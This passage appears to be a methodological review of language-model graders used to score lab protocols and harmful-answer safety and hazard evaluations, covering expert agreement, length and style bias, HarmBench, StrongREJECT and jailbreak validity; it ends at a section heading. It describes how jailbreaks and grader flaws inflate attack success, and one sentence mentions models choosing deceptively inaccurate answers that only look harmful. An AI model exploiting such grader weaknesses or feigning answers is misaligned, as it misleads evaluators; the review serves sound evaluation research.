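Persaud and colleagues built a grader to score written protocols, and Dev and colleagues used 48 expert-marked answers from that work to compare grading methods. In *From Intention to Implementation*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024) graded protocols for analysing biological data on a computer. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models repair faulty protocols and graded the repairs. Sivakumar and colleagues graded advice on adapting published protocols to new experiments.

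| Study | Who wrote the answers | Grader | What the rubric asked | Role of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues | Mistral-7B (48 answers) | Five models, including GPT-4.1 | Does the answer contain each of 1 to 22 items? | Three biologists marked every answer |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4o (18 protocols) | GPT-4o | Is the protocol complete, detailed, correct and well ordered? | Three experts reviewed the grader's verdicts |
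| Li and colleagues | Ten systems (repairs of 2,000 protocols) | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Does the repair fix the error? 0, 1 or 2 | Two experts scored each repair in a 30% sample |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Nine models (149 tasks, ten attempts each) | GPT-5.6 Terra | Does the answer meet each weighted item? 0, 1 or 2 | Experts reviewed the tasks and rubrics, not the answers |

Persaud and colleagues used their grader to score 11 models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest, and scores rose with general reasoning ability. A grader that measured knowledge of laboratory work would produce this pattern, but so could one that rewarded fluent writing, because stronger models also tend to write better.

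### Agreement with biologists

Dev and colleagues used the average of the three biologists' marks for each answer as the correct score. GPT-4.1, given the biologists' rubric in a single prompt, had a normalised error of 0.120, compared with 0.187 for the three non-expert research assistants.

GPT-4.1's advantage over the assistants is uncertain. In a regression with three runs of GPT-4.1, its error was 0.134, which put it a statistically significant 5.3 percentage points ahead. When Dev and colleagues added a term for each grader, to allow for some being more accurate than others, the gap fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.

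The smaller figure, 1.5 points, is hard to interpret. Each grader is either a person or a model, so a regression can't separate the effect of that difference from the effects of individual graders without using particular graders as a baseline. The figure may therefore compare GPT-4.1 with only one of the three assistants. Dev and colleagues calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points. Their report is inconsistent about whether the instructions discouraged the assistants from using outside resources, so the assistants may have had help from a language model with some of their marks.

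A low error doesn't prove that a grader can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose experts score a set of weak answers out of 10, giving three answers a 1, four a 2 and three a 3. A grader that gives every answer a 2 has a normalised error of 0.06, half of GPT-4.1's, but its scores don't show which answers are better.

Something similar probably happened in another of Dev and colleagues' tests, which used logs of AI agents placing orders with a DNA supplier. With one kind of prompt, four models had the same error, 0.188, most likely because they gave every log the same score. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4.1's error on those logs was 0.038, so it was clearly telling the logs apart. The same comparison for the 48 biology answers would show how good an error of 0.120 is.

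Dev and colleagues report strong alignment between graders and experts, but they also cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which graders' scores correlated poorly with expert judgments in specialised fields. The difference between error and discrimination may help to reconcile these findings, because graders can have a low average error and still correlate poorly with experts. The studies also used different tasks and models, which could explain the disagreement equally well.

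### Five grading methods

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a model as a grader:

- **Single rubric:** the model reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one pass.
- **List of items:** the item-by-item grading described earlier.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights using artificial answers.
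- **DSPy:** a program of that name searches for a prompt that lowers the error on artificial answers.

They tried four of these methods on the biology answers. Criteria decomposition was meant for more subjective tasks, but even there its error was always higher than the best method's. The table shows the normalised errors.

| Grader | Single rubric | List of items | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
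| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.215 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, based on all four of their datasets. On the biology answers, however, the list of items had a lower average error, mainly because it helped the weaker graders. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric, but those differences are well within the margin of error. All five graders are now old, and Dev and colleagues left out models with built-in reasoning because of their cost and because their scores are less repeatable.

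Dev and colleagues also found that the error from the list of items fell as the lists got longer. If they divided the error by the number of items, as in their main results, some of the fall happened simply because random mistakes partly cancel when a grader adds up many items. The error per item then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for a list of n items. A bias towards long answers wouldn't shrink this way, because its mistakes all push the score in the same direction.

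The metaprompting instructions ask for rubrics based on more than "surface fluency alone". The rewritten rubrics raised the error for four of the five graders. This is a poor test of whether the rubrics reduce style bias, because the answers probably differed little in style.

### Answers from a single small model

Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote all 48 answers. A grader might add a point to any answer with headings and exact values. This bias would have no effect on the error if none of Mistral-7B's answers had these features, and it would look like ordinary leniency if all of them did. In either case, the bias would become a problem only when an evaluator compared Mistral-7B with a model that writes differently.

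A small model also probably wrote few nearly complete answers, which are where good writing around a fatal error matters most. The expert marks are therefore little evidence of how a grader would treat a newer model's polished, detailed protocols.

The rubric also limits the evidence. The research assistants were instructed to give a 0 or 1 "for the presence of each item", with no partial points. Taken literally, this could give credit for a step with the wrong value, such as separating the DNA strands in PCR at 65 °C, unless the item states the right temperature. Because the biologists, the assistants and the model all used the same rubric, they could agree closely about which items an answer contains and still all overrate a procedure that doesn't work.

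Dev and colleagues say the biologists' scoring guides also cover clarity of explanation, so some of the credit for clear writing is deliberate. A test for style bias would have to exclude any items on clarity.

### Missing steps and wrong steps

Luo and colleagues built BioResearcher, a system in which several copies of GPT-4o search the literature, design a protocol and write the code to carry it out. They checked their grader, also GPT-4o, separately on each of five qualities. The system wrote 18 protocols for a single research objective, and the grader graded them. Three experts then reviewed its verdicts and reasons, and the majority decided whether each was valid.

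| Quality | How GPT-4o assessed it | Accuracy | Agreement among experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Listed the steps to add | 91.1% | 0.66 |
| Detail | Gave a score from 0 to 1 | 88.9% | 0.92 |
| Structure | Gave a score from 0 to 1 | 75.9% | 0.90 |
| Logical order | Checked the position of each step | 75.0% | 0.88 |
| Correctness | Checked each step for factual errors | 71.3% | 0.95 |

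GPT-4o was least accurate on correctness, at 71.3%, the quality on which the experts agreed most. The experts gave the same protocols an average correctness score of 0.85, which means they judged at least 85% of the steps correct. A grader that approved every step without reading it would therefore have matched the experts at least 85% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o must also have rejected many correct steps, because missing every wrong step would account for at most 15 of the 29 percentage points of error. This assumes that the experts marked a verdict invalid only when its conclusion was wrong. They also checked the reasons, so they may have rejected some correct verdicts for bad explanations.

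The 91.1% for completeness may partly reflect an easy test, since a grader can nearly always think of a sensible step to add. Experts may also differ about which additions are necessary, which would explain their lower agreement.

Li and colleagues gave models the harder task of finding and repairing one particular error. They planted 500 errors of each of four kinds in protocols from public sources. A model had to name the kind of error and correct the protocol without seeing the original. The table gives the results for two strong models, with repair scores out of 100.

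| Planted error | Example | Claude Opus 5: named the kind | Claude Opus 5: repair score | GPT-5.6 Sol: named the kind | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 4 °C instead of 37 °C | 79.4% | 61.2 | 72.6% | 52.6 |
| Missing step | No step to stop a reaction before washing | 78.4% | 38.9 | 79.6% | 39.0 |
| Inconsistent steps | Reagents for a different number of samples | 54.4% | 56.2 | 48.4% | 55.3 |
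| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount" instead of 500 µL | 47.4% | 25.3 | 48.2% | 26.8 |

The models usually detected that a step was missing but often failed to restore it properly. They might have looked much more capable if they had only been asked to suggest useful additions, as in Luo and colleagues' completeness test.

Both models identified vagueness as the fault less than half the time. This is a concern for grading because "add an appropriate amount of buffer" sounds like normal laboratory writing, and a model that can't supply the right volume can easily produce it. A grader with a reference answer could detect the missing volume. The low repair scores for vague instructions are less worrying, since the rest of the protocol may not indicate the original volume.

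### Formulas that favour long protocols

Luo and colleagues found that protocols with shorter steps tended to get higher scores for correctness, because a longer step has more room for factual errors. To offset this, they multiplied the share of correct steps by a brevity penalty, B:

B = 1 if l > L

B = max(e^(1 − L/l), 0.5) if l ≤ L

Here l is the average number of sentences per step, counting only sentences of more than six words. L is 4.42, the average across 315 protocols. A protocol with four sentences per step keeps 90% of its score, and one with three keeps 62%. At about 2.6 sentences per step, a protocol loses half its score, even if every step is right.

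The penalty had a large effect on Luo and colleagues' comparison of BioResearcher with three simpler systems. The last column shows the comparison without it, assuming that all the simpler systems' protocols received the maximum penalty and none of BioResearcher's received any.

| System | Sentences per step | Reported correctness | Estimated share of correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 1.3 | 0.483 | 97% |
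| ReAct | 1.2 | 0.484 | 97% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 1.2 | 0.483 | 97% |
| BioResearcher | 7.3 | 0.895 | 90% |

Luo and colleagues report that BioResearcher beat the best other system by 84.9% on correctness. Without the penalty, it would probably have come last on correctness. It would still lead on the total of the five scores, but by about 0.35 points instead of 0.84.

There is a reasonable case for some adjustment, because a step that reads "normalise the data" gives no setting that could be wrong. Luo and colleagues took the idea of adjusting from BLEU, a measure of machine translation. The extra detail in BioResearcher's protocols also seems to have been useful, since 63% of their tasks led to code that ran, while code based on the other protocols almost never did.

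Detail already has its own score, so the penalty makes it count twice. The penalty also depends only on the number of sentences, so padding would remove it as effectively as useful instructions would.

Counting errors per claim would be a fairer adjustment. As a rough illustration, if errors are independent and equally likely in every sentence, the estimates in the table imply an error in about 2.7% of the simpler systems' sentences and 1.5% of BioResearcher's. BioResearcher would then score better without any penalty for brevity. These rates depend on the graders' verdicts, and a grader that raises false alarms will also flag more false errors in longer steps.

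The penalty may also have exaggerated the benefit of BioResearcher's automatic reviewers, which check drafts as the system writes them. In a test of the design stage, adding them raised correctness from 0.901 to 0.946 but also lengthened the average step from 4.6 to 6.5 sentences. Some protocols written without reviewers must have been near or below the 4.42 threshold, so part of the gain probably came from avoiding the penalty.

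The completeness score also favours length, though less obviously. It is n / (n + a), where n is the number of steps in the protocol and a is the number the grader would add. Suppose a grader would add two steps to a four-step recipe for cake flour. The recipe scores 4/6, or 67%. If the writer splits each step in two without changing the instructions, and the grader would still add two, the score rises to 8/10, or 80%.

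BioResearcher may have benefited from this. Its protocols averaged 34 steps, and its completeness score of 0.659 implies that the graders identified roughly 18 missing steps. The protocols from RAG, the best of the simpler systems, averaged 9 steps, and the graders identified about 13 missing steps. BioResearcher scored higher even though the graders identified more missing steps in its protocols.

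### Averages that hide individual disagreements

Li and colleagues ran the largest expert check of the group. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each repair against a reference, giving 2 for a full repair, 1 for a repair with a minor fault and 0 for a failure. Eight biologists then scored a 30% sample, with two of them independently scoring each repair without knowing which model had written it or seeing the graders' scores. If the sample covered all ten systems in the main comparison, it included about 6,000 repairs of planted errors.

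The biologists also checked samples from three other grading tasks in the study. Across the four tasks, the biologists' overall score differed from the graders' by −1.6 to +1.8 percentage points.

This is good evidence against overall leniency or harshness, but opposite mistakes cancel out in an average, as in the earlier example of short and long procedures. The graders could score one model's polished repairs too high and another's plain ones too low without changing the overall figure. Li and colleagues sampled repairs from each model separately, so they could check for this by reporting the difference between experts and graders for each model.

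### Why agreement between models isn't enough

Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra mark all the answers, one rubric item at a time. For comparison, Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the 149 tasks with the same instructions. The two models gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level on the scale of 0, 1 and 2.

Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant difference in scoring in their main text, but their detailed results show that Claude Opus 5 scored all nine models more generously, and none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero.

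| Model that wrote the answers | Score from GPT-5.6 Terra | Score from Claude Opus 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.550 | 0.656 | +0.106 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.476 | 0.549 | +0.073 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.465 | 0.513 | +0.048 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.432 | 0.498 | +0.066 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.425 | 0.479 | +0.054 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.391 | 0.432 | +0.041 |
| Inkling | 0.383 | 0.442 | +0.059 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.305 | 0.330 | +0.025 |
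| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.295 | 0.338 | +0.043 |
| All nine | 0.414 | 0.471 | +0.057 |

When the two graders differed, Claude Opus 5 usually gave the higher mark. This works out to about 80% of those cases if all the items had equal weight. The choice of grader had little effect on the ranking, with only two pairs of neighbouring models changing places.

Claude Opus 5 raised the score of its own answers the most, by 0.106, compared with an average of 0.051 for the other eight models' answers. It may favour its own way of writing, or it may give credit for correct points that GPT-5.6 Terra missed. Better answers also tended to get larger increases regardless of which model wrote them, which explains some of the gap. The answers have no expert marks to show which grader was more accurate.

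Even perfect agreement between the two graders wouldn't rule out a shared bias. Suppose each grader's score is the answer's true quality q, plus a bonus b for each unit of polish s, plus its own random error:

First grader: q + bs + e₁

Second grader: q + bs + e₂

The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂. The shared bonus for polish cancels out, so comparing the graders can't detect it, however large it is. Comparing models can reveal only the part of a bias that they don't share. Averaging the two scores, as Li and colleagues do, reduces the random error but leaves the bonus unchanged.

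Graders sometimes share biases. Four of the five graders in Soumik's test clearly preferred markdown, and all five of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding. Human experts can share a bias with graders too, but their marks are a more useful check because they can draw on experience of what works in a laboratory.

GPT-5.6 Terra marked each item separately but received the whole response, so fluent writing around a weak instruction could still affect the mark for that item.

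### Materials for a direct test

Li and colleagues have already produced much of what a direct test of length and style bias would need. They rewrote each of 50 protocols ten times without changing its meaning, twice for each of five kinds of change: reordering the content, replacing words, adding context, changing the structure and converting units. Experts checked that each rewrite kept the original's operations, values, conditions and relationships between steps.

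Li and colleagues used these rewrites to test whether their software extracted the same actions from each version. An evaluator could instead have a grader score the originals and rewrites as answers. Rewrites that add context would test for verbosity bias, and those that change structure or vocabulary would test for style bias. If the score differences for one kind of rewrite had a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100 across protocols, testing 50 protocols would measure the average bias to within about 3 points. Testing for confident-tone bias would require new rewrites, because none of the five kinds adds or removes expressions of doubt.

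Planting the same error in each original and its rewrites would also show whether added context or a different structure hides the error from graders, as in the eight-version test described earlier.

Sivakumar and colleagues' data could support an easier first check. Each model attempted every task ten times, so an evaluator could test whether a model's longer attempts at a task score higher than its shorter ones. This would control for differences between models and between tasks, but experts would still have to check whether the longer attempts contained more correct advice.

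## Graders of attack plans and other harmful answers

A language model can respond to a harmful request with a plan that wouldn't work. That answer should count against the model in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because it should have declined, but should earn little credit in a test for dangerous capabilities, because nobody could carry out the plan. The two tests need different scores, but many graders return only one.

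Compliance is how far a model goes along with a harmful request, and workability is whether following its answer would achieve the aim. Workability depends much more than compliance on whether the steps are correct. Harmful language is distinct from both. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a toxic answer may not address the request at all, while a harmful one may use neutral language.

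For a harmless comparison, suppose a bakery tells its chatbot to keep the cake flour recipe secret, and a customer asks for it.

| Chatbot's answer | Complies? | Works? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't share that." | No | No |
| "Sure, here is our secret recipe!" and nothing else | In tone only | No |
| Two polished pages on sifting, with no cornstarch | Yes | No |
| "Swap two tablespoons per cup for cornstarch, then sift." | Yes | Yes |
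| "I'm sorry, I can't share that", then the same one-line recipe | Yes | Yes |

A grader that checks for compliance should treat the last three answers alike, but one that checks whether the procedure would work should pass only the last two, which are also the most plainly written.

### HarmBench's rules

HarmBench is a widely used test of how models respond to harmful requests. Dev and colleagues included it in their comparison of grading methods, using 596 answers from 24 models. The rubric, which they reprinted, runs from 0 for a refusal to 3 for an answer that fully complies and is "seemingly helpful".

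Two of its rules would cause trouble in a test of workability. One is "Vague or very short instances do not count." The other accepts any clear attempt and includes the note "it is OK if generated code has errors". An unbiased grader that applied the rubric exactly could give the two pages on sifting a 3 and the one-line recipe a 0.

Both rules are reasonable for measuring compliance. A model that writes faulty malicious code has still failed to refuse, and a fragment of a few words may not show much. Under the rubric, graders must also count an answer with warnings if the harmful behaviour still occurs, which should keep them from penalising a cautious tone. The problem arises when someone treats a high HarmBench score as evidence that a model can do what it was asked.

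The human marks don't measure workability either. Three people gave each answer a 0 or a 1, and Dev and colleagues added the marks to get a target from 0 to 3. A target of 2 means that two of the three people gave the answer a 1, whereas the rubric defines 2 as "moderate help". GPT-4.1 had a normalised error of only 0.098 against these targets, but this shows only that it agreed with the people about compliance.

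### Useless answers that score well

Many tests of this kind use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated graders of the time rated jailbreaks as far more effective than human judges did. Its explanation is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, and a grader that mainly measures willingness to answer misses the drop in answer quality. StrongREJECT's own grader scores how much useful information an answer provides, and its scores matched human judgments more closely than those of several earlier methods.

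Other graders had the same fault. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that graders working from a prompt tend to overrate empty promises, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. One grader gave an average score of 4.66 to answers that only repeated the request, and 4.01 to harmful answers that began with a refusal and then complied. In the bakery example, that grader would score a repetition of the customer's question above the apology followed by the recipe.

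*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack can appear to succeed just by generating many candidates until the grader wrongly passes one. If a grader passes 10% of useless answers and its mistakes are independent, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of 20 useless answers.

### Plausible plans that would fail

A detailed plan with wrong steps is harder to spot than an empty promise. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested six grading methods on 154 answers of that kind. The answers came from an earlier study, from models that had the option of responding to a harmful request with a deliberately inaccurate answer that only looked harmful, and chose to do so.

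They also tested whether the methods detect steps in the wrong order, using 137 procedures from wikiHow. Each procedure appeared in its original order, in another order that should still work, and in an order that breaks a dependency between steps. The wording of the steps never changed. The last two columns of the table cover only procedures that the method passed in their original order.

| Grading method | Deliberately wrong answers passed | Verdicts changed by a workable reordering | Verdicts changed by an unworkable reordering |
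|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 57.8% | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Single prompt with web search | 57.1% | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 9.6% | 61.0% |

All six methods used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the differences come from the methods. JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. SEAV, Wu and colleagues' own method, extracts the steps, checks each against web sources, works out which steps depend on which, and then scores from 0 to 1 how well someone could follow the procedure.

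StrongREJECT improved on graders that rewarded empty answers, but here it passed nearly every deliberately wrong answer. It also passed 136 of the 137 wikiHow procedures and changed its verdict on only about two of them when their steps were put in an order that no longer worked. A grader can reward information that looks useful without being able to tell whether it is right.

The 42.2% for SEAV is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues didn't check each answer for errors, so some of the 154 may have been workable. SEAV also counts any score above 0.25 as a success, and 0.50 on its scale means only "partially actionable", so a plan with a serious fault could score 0.50 and still count as a success.

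Wu and colleagues conclude that only SEAV gives stable verdicts and is also sensitive to order. The single prompt with web search arguably did as well or better, since its last two columns differ by 68 points and SEAV's by 51. But it passed only 60 of the 137 procedures in their original order, possibly because the grader was deciding whether they were successful jailbreaks, and ordinary wikiHow instructions are harmless. If so, even this test mixes compliance with workability.

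Wu and colleagues also used SEAV to regrade answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public test sets. On three of the four, SEAV rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers. Because these rates come from a grader, they are only a rough estimate of how many "successes" would fail in practice.

Wu and colleagues report that 94.7% of prompts ask for instructions, but they counted only prompts whose answers already had a sequence of steps. Those were 322 of the 807 answers they sampled (40%), so the 94.7% doesn't measure how often harmful requests in general call for a procedure. Workability in this sense may not apply to the other answers, such as insults or false news stories.

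### Length and apologies in safety verdicts

There is good evidence that length hardly affects which of two answers a grader judges safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 graders compare pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The 576 prompts covered misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and two kinds of sexual content.

In one test, the grader compared an answer with an altered copy, so the right verdict was a tie. The copy could be a longer paraphrase with the same meaning, or the full original answer after an apology in which the chatbot claims it can't respond. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave the grader answers from two different models and measured how much an alteration changed one model's win rate.

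The table gives results for six of the graders. A positive number means that the alteration made an answer seem safer.

| Grader | Apology, against its own copy | Longer, against its own copy | Apology, between models | Longer, between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 | +15 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −14 | +13 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −12 | +10 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +8 | +6 | 0 |
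| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | +8 | −8 | −1 |

In comparisons between models, extra length changed the win rate by at most about 2 points for any of the 11 graders. An apology changed it by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29. Fake sources tended to make an answer seem less safe.

The small effect of length is reassuring for people who compare the safety of two models, but it is weaker evidence that length matters little when graders score attack plans. The graders had to pick the safer answer, which they could do correctly without knowing whether any instructions would work. The prompts also covered areas where technical procedures are probably rare, and all 11 graders date from 2024 or earlier.

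The minus signs mean that GPT-4 Turbo tended to call the longer copy of an answer less safe than the original. If the answer was harmful, that amounts to treating more words as more harm, the same direction as verbosity bias in a capability score. But some of the answers were safe, and the published figures don't separate them from the harmful ones.

The apology result matters more for plans because an apology before a complete set of instructions doesn't stop anyone from following them. A grader that marks the answer as safer because it opens with an apology would understate both compliance and workability.

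Larger models agreed with human raters more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently harder to mislead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better results from a panel of three graders with opposing biases, though apologies and the order of the answers still affected its judgments.

### Disagreement over what counts as safe

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) splits the idea of a safe answer into six yes-or-no criteria, including refusal, safety, helpfulness and warnings. Six graders applied these criteria to a set of answers. Some of the answers responded to requests about violence and crime. Others gave advice or made decisions in regulated areas, such as estimating someone's credit score.

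The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. On violence and crime, the six graders' English verdicts on safety matched 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On regulated advice, they matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance.

Much of that disagreement was over what "safe" meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. The other graders mostly accepted the advice. Agreement on refusal was higher in both groups, probably because a refusal is visible in the text.

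Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways while keeping its facts and overall assessment. The rewrites included assertive and hedged, formal and conversational, and compressed and expanded versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on versions of the same answer matched 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's matched 85% of the time. The other four graders' verdicts matched at least 97% of the time, but often because they called nearly everything safe. Command-A's verdicts matched 98% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.08.

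These figures combine all ten styles, so they don't show whether tone, length or something else changed the verdicts. Some of the changed verdicts may also have been justified, since an assertive prediction of a stranger's credit score is arguably less safe than a tentative one that gives the same number.

The researchers also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts. The model was better at recognising what an answer contained than what it lacked, such as a disclaimer. In several cases it mentioned a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the answer safe. A grader with the same weaknesses could overlook a missing step in a plan, or describe a fatal error and still pass the plan.

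### Refusals and polish in hazard evaluations

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities mainly measure whether an answer would work, but refusals can still affect their scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models help novices with difficult biology questions. One of their eight task sets was a long virology design problem. Four models also attempted it alone, ten times each, and a refusal scored 0.

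Under that rule, a model that scores 60% when it answers but refuses half the time averages 30%, the same as a model that always answers and scores 30%. The 30% average fairly estimates what a user would get from one attempt with the safeguards on, but it understates what the refusing model could do if someone got past them. OpenAI reported both kinds of figure for GPT-6 Astra on TroubleshootingBench.

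Zhang and colleagues mainly compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Style could exaggerate the benefit of using a model in a comparison like this, because people with a language model will probably hand in longer and more fluent work, and a grader that rewards fluency would give them higher scores.

Style bias can't explain all of the benefit Zhang and colleagues found. Five of the eight sets of tasks use fixed answer options, so wording can't affect the mark. On one of these five, novices with language models scored about four times as high as those without. For written plans, an evaluator could check for style bias by rewriting both groups' work in one plain style before grading, as long as an expert confirms that the steps haven't changed.

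### What developers disclose about grading

Readers often can't tell how a developer graded a plan. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their tests for biological risk. Automatically marked questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Style is unlikely to affect the grades on those questions. The companies usually described their other tests much less well.

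One example is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Anthropic didn't publish the rubric, so outsiders couldn't check how it treated length, clarity or a fatal error. Ho and Berg couldn't work out the scale either, because the group with only the internet scored 25% and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%.

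Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed rubric for a dangerous plan could help someone carry it out. Ho and Berg argue that companies also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. Their June 2025 review predates the 2026 system cards, so it is a poor guide to current practice.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. For any test, a developer should describe how it created the grading criteria and checked their quality. The other requirements depend on who did the grading:

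- If people graded the answers, the report should describe who they were, how they worked and how well they agreed.
- If a model graded them, the report should name the model and any changes made to it, describe the process, and state whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones.

The standard also calls for an example question and answer, measures of uncertainty, and a statement of which results would show that a model has or lacks the capability of concern. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

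These disclosures would answer many of Ho and Berg's complaints. But the standard covers reporting, not the quality of the tests, and its summary checklist has no item on fatal errors or on sensitivity to length and style. A developer could meet the requirement on comparisons by reporting that two language models agreed, even though both might give high marks to the same well-written mistakes. The example answer would be more informative if it were a high-scoring plan with an expert's opinion on whether it would work. If the topic is hazardous, only the independent body should see the example.

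### Changing the style of a plan

None of these studies changed the style of an attack plan without changing whether the plan would work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND paper on graders, comes closest. It describes software that changes the length or layout of answers while keeping their facts, then checks whether a grader's verdict stays the same.

The researchers used it on four graders with answers from HarmBench and from FORTRESS, a test of misuse that affects national security and public safety. They describe the graders as robust on both, though on HarmBench changes to spacing and indentation caused more trouble than changes to content. The same graders were less stable when scoring school essays from 1 to 6.

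There are several reasons not to rely on this result for plans:

- Each test had only ten answers. A grader that kept its verdict on all ten could still change it for as many as 26% of similar answers.
- The graders mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts, which hide small changes. An additive score for a plan is more like the essay scale.
- GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. It mostly refused the violent and criminal requests in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, and if it often refused here too, many of the rewrites were just longer or shorter refusals.
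- The expected verdict was about harm or compliance, so the answers didn't need to be workable.

Wu and colleagues' reordered wikiHow procedures would suit the eight-version test described earlier, and no one would have to handle a dangerous plan. Each procedure already has a working version and a failing version, with the same steps in the same words but in a different order. An evaluator could also add an opening apology to some of them. A grader might still behave differently on hazardous topics, so a small test on real material, run by people cleared to see it, would be a useful check.

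### False alarms and missed capabilities

A grader can raise a false alarm by overrating a polished plan that wouldn't work, or miss a capability by underrating a terse plan that would work. An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each mistake can correct for both when estimating how many of a model's plans work.

Let p be the share of plans that work, s the share of working plans that the grader passes, and f the share of failing plans that it passes. The grader's overall pass rate is

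p × s + (1 − p) × f,

so the evaluator can estimate p as

(pass rate − f) / (s − f).

This works only if s and f are the same for the new model as for the answers used to measure them. A bias towards polish makes them differ. Suppose an evaluator measures s as 90% and f as 5% on older models' plans, then tests two new models.

| | Polished model | Terse model |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that really work | 0% | 30% |
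| Working plans the grader passes | – | 60% |
| Failing plans the grader passes | 20% | 5% |
| Overall pass rate | 20% | 21.5% |
| Estimated share that work | 18% | 19% |

The evaluator would conclude that the two models are about equally dangerous, even though one can't produce a working plan and nearly a third of the other's plans work.

A false alarm is usually easier to correct than a missed capability. A high score leads someone to bring in experts, who find that the plans fail. In the meantime, the false alarm can delay a release, restrict useful answers and take up scarce specialists' time. A low score rarely leads to a second look, so the capability can go unnoticed until someone uses it. McCaslin and colleagues note that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, is often irreversible, which makes a miss especially serious in that case.

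An evaluator deciding which plans experts should read can weigh the harm of missing a workable plan against that of an unnecessary review. If the miss is 20 times as bad, a plan is worth reviewing whenever its chance of working is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A grader's pass mark is often much stricter than that.

Reviewing only the highest-scoring plans would catch false alarms but miss terse plans that work. Experts should also read a random sample of low-scoring plans, with extra weight on short ones and those that open with an apology. If 5% of the low-scoring plans work, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

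Overrating can also hide capabilities. Suppose a grader passes 80% of an older model's plans because they read well, although none would work. If a newer model's plans do work and the grader passes 90% of them, the score rises by only ten points. An evaluator who dismissed the older model's high score as a false alarm may dismiss the newer model's too.

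## Reference procedures and item-by-item rubrics

A reference answer lets a grader check instructions mostly by comparing two texts, so it doesn't need to be able to do the task itself. If the reference for making cake flour adds cornstarch and the answer doesn't, the grader can detect the omission even if it couldn't produce the recipe. The reference gives the grader a better basis for its score than tone or polish, but it doesn't remove every bias. GPT-4o marked down hedged trivia answers even when its prompt included the right answer.

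### Who wrote the reference, and who checked it

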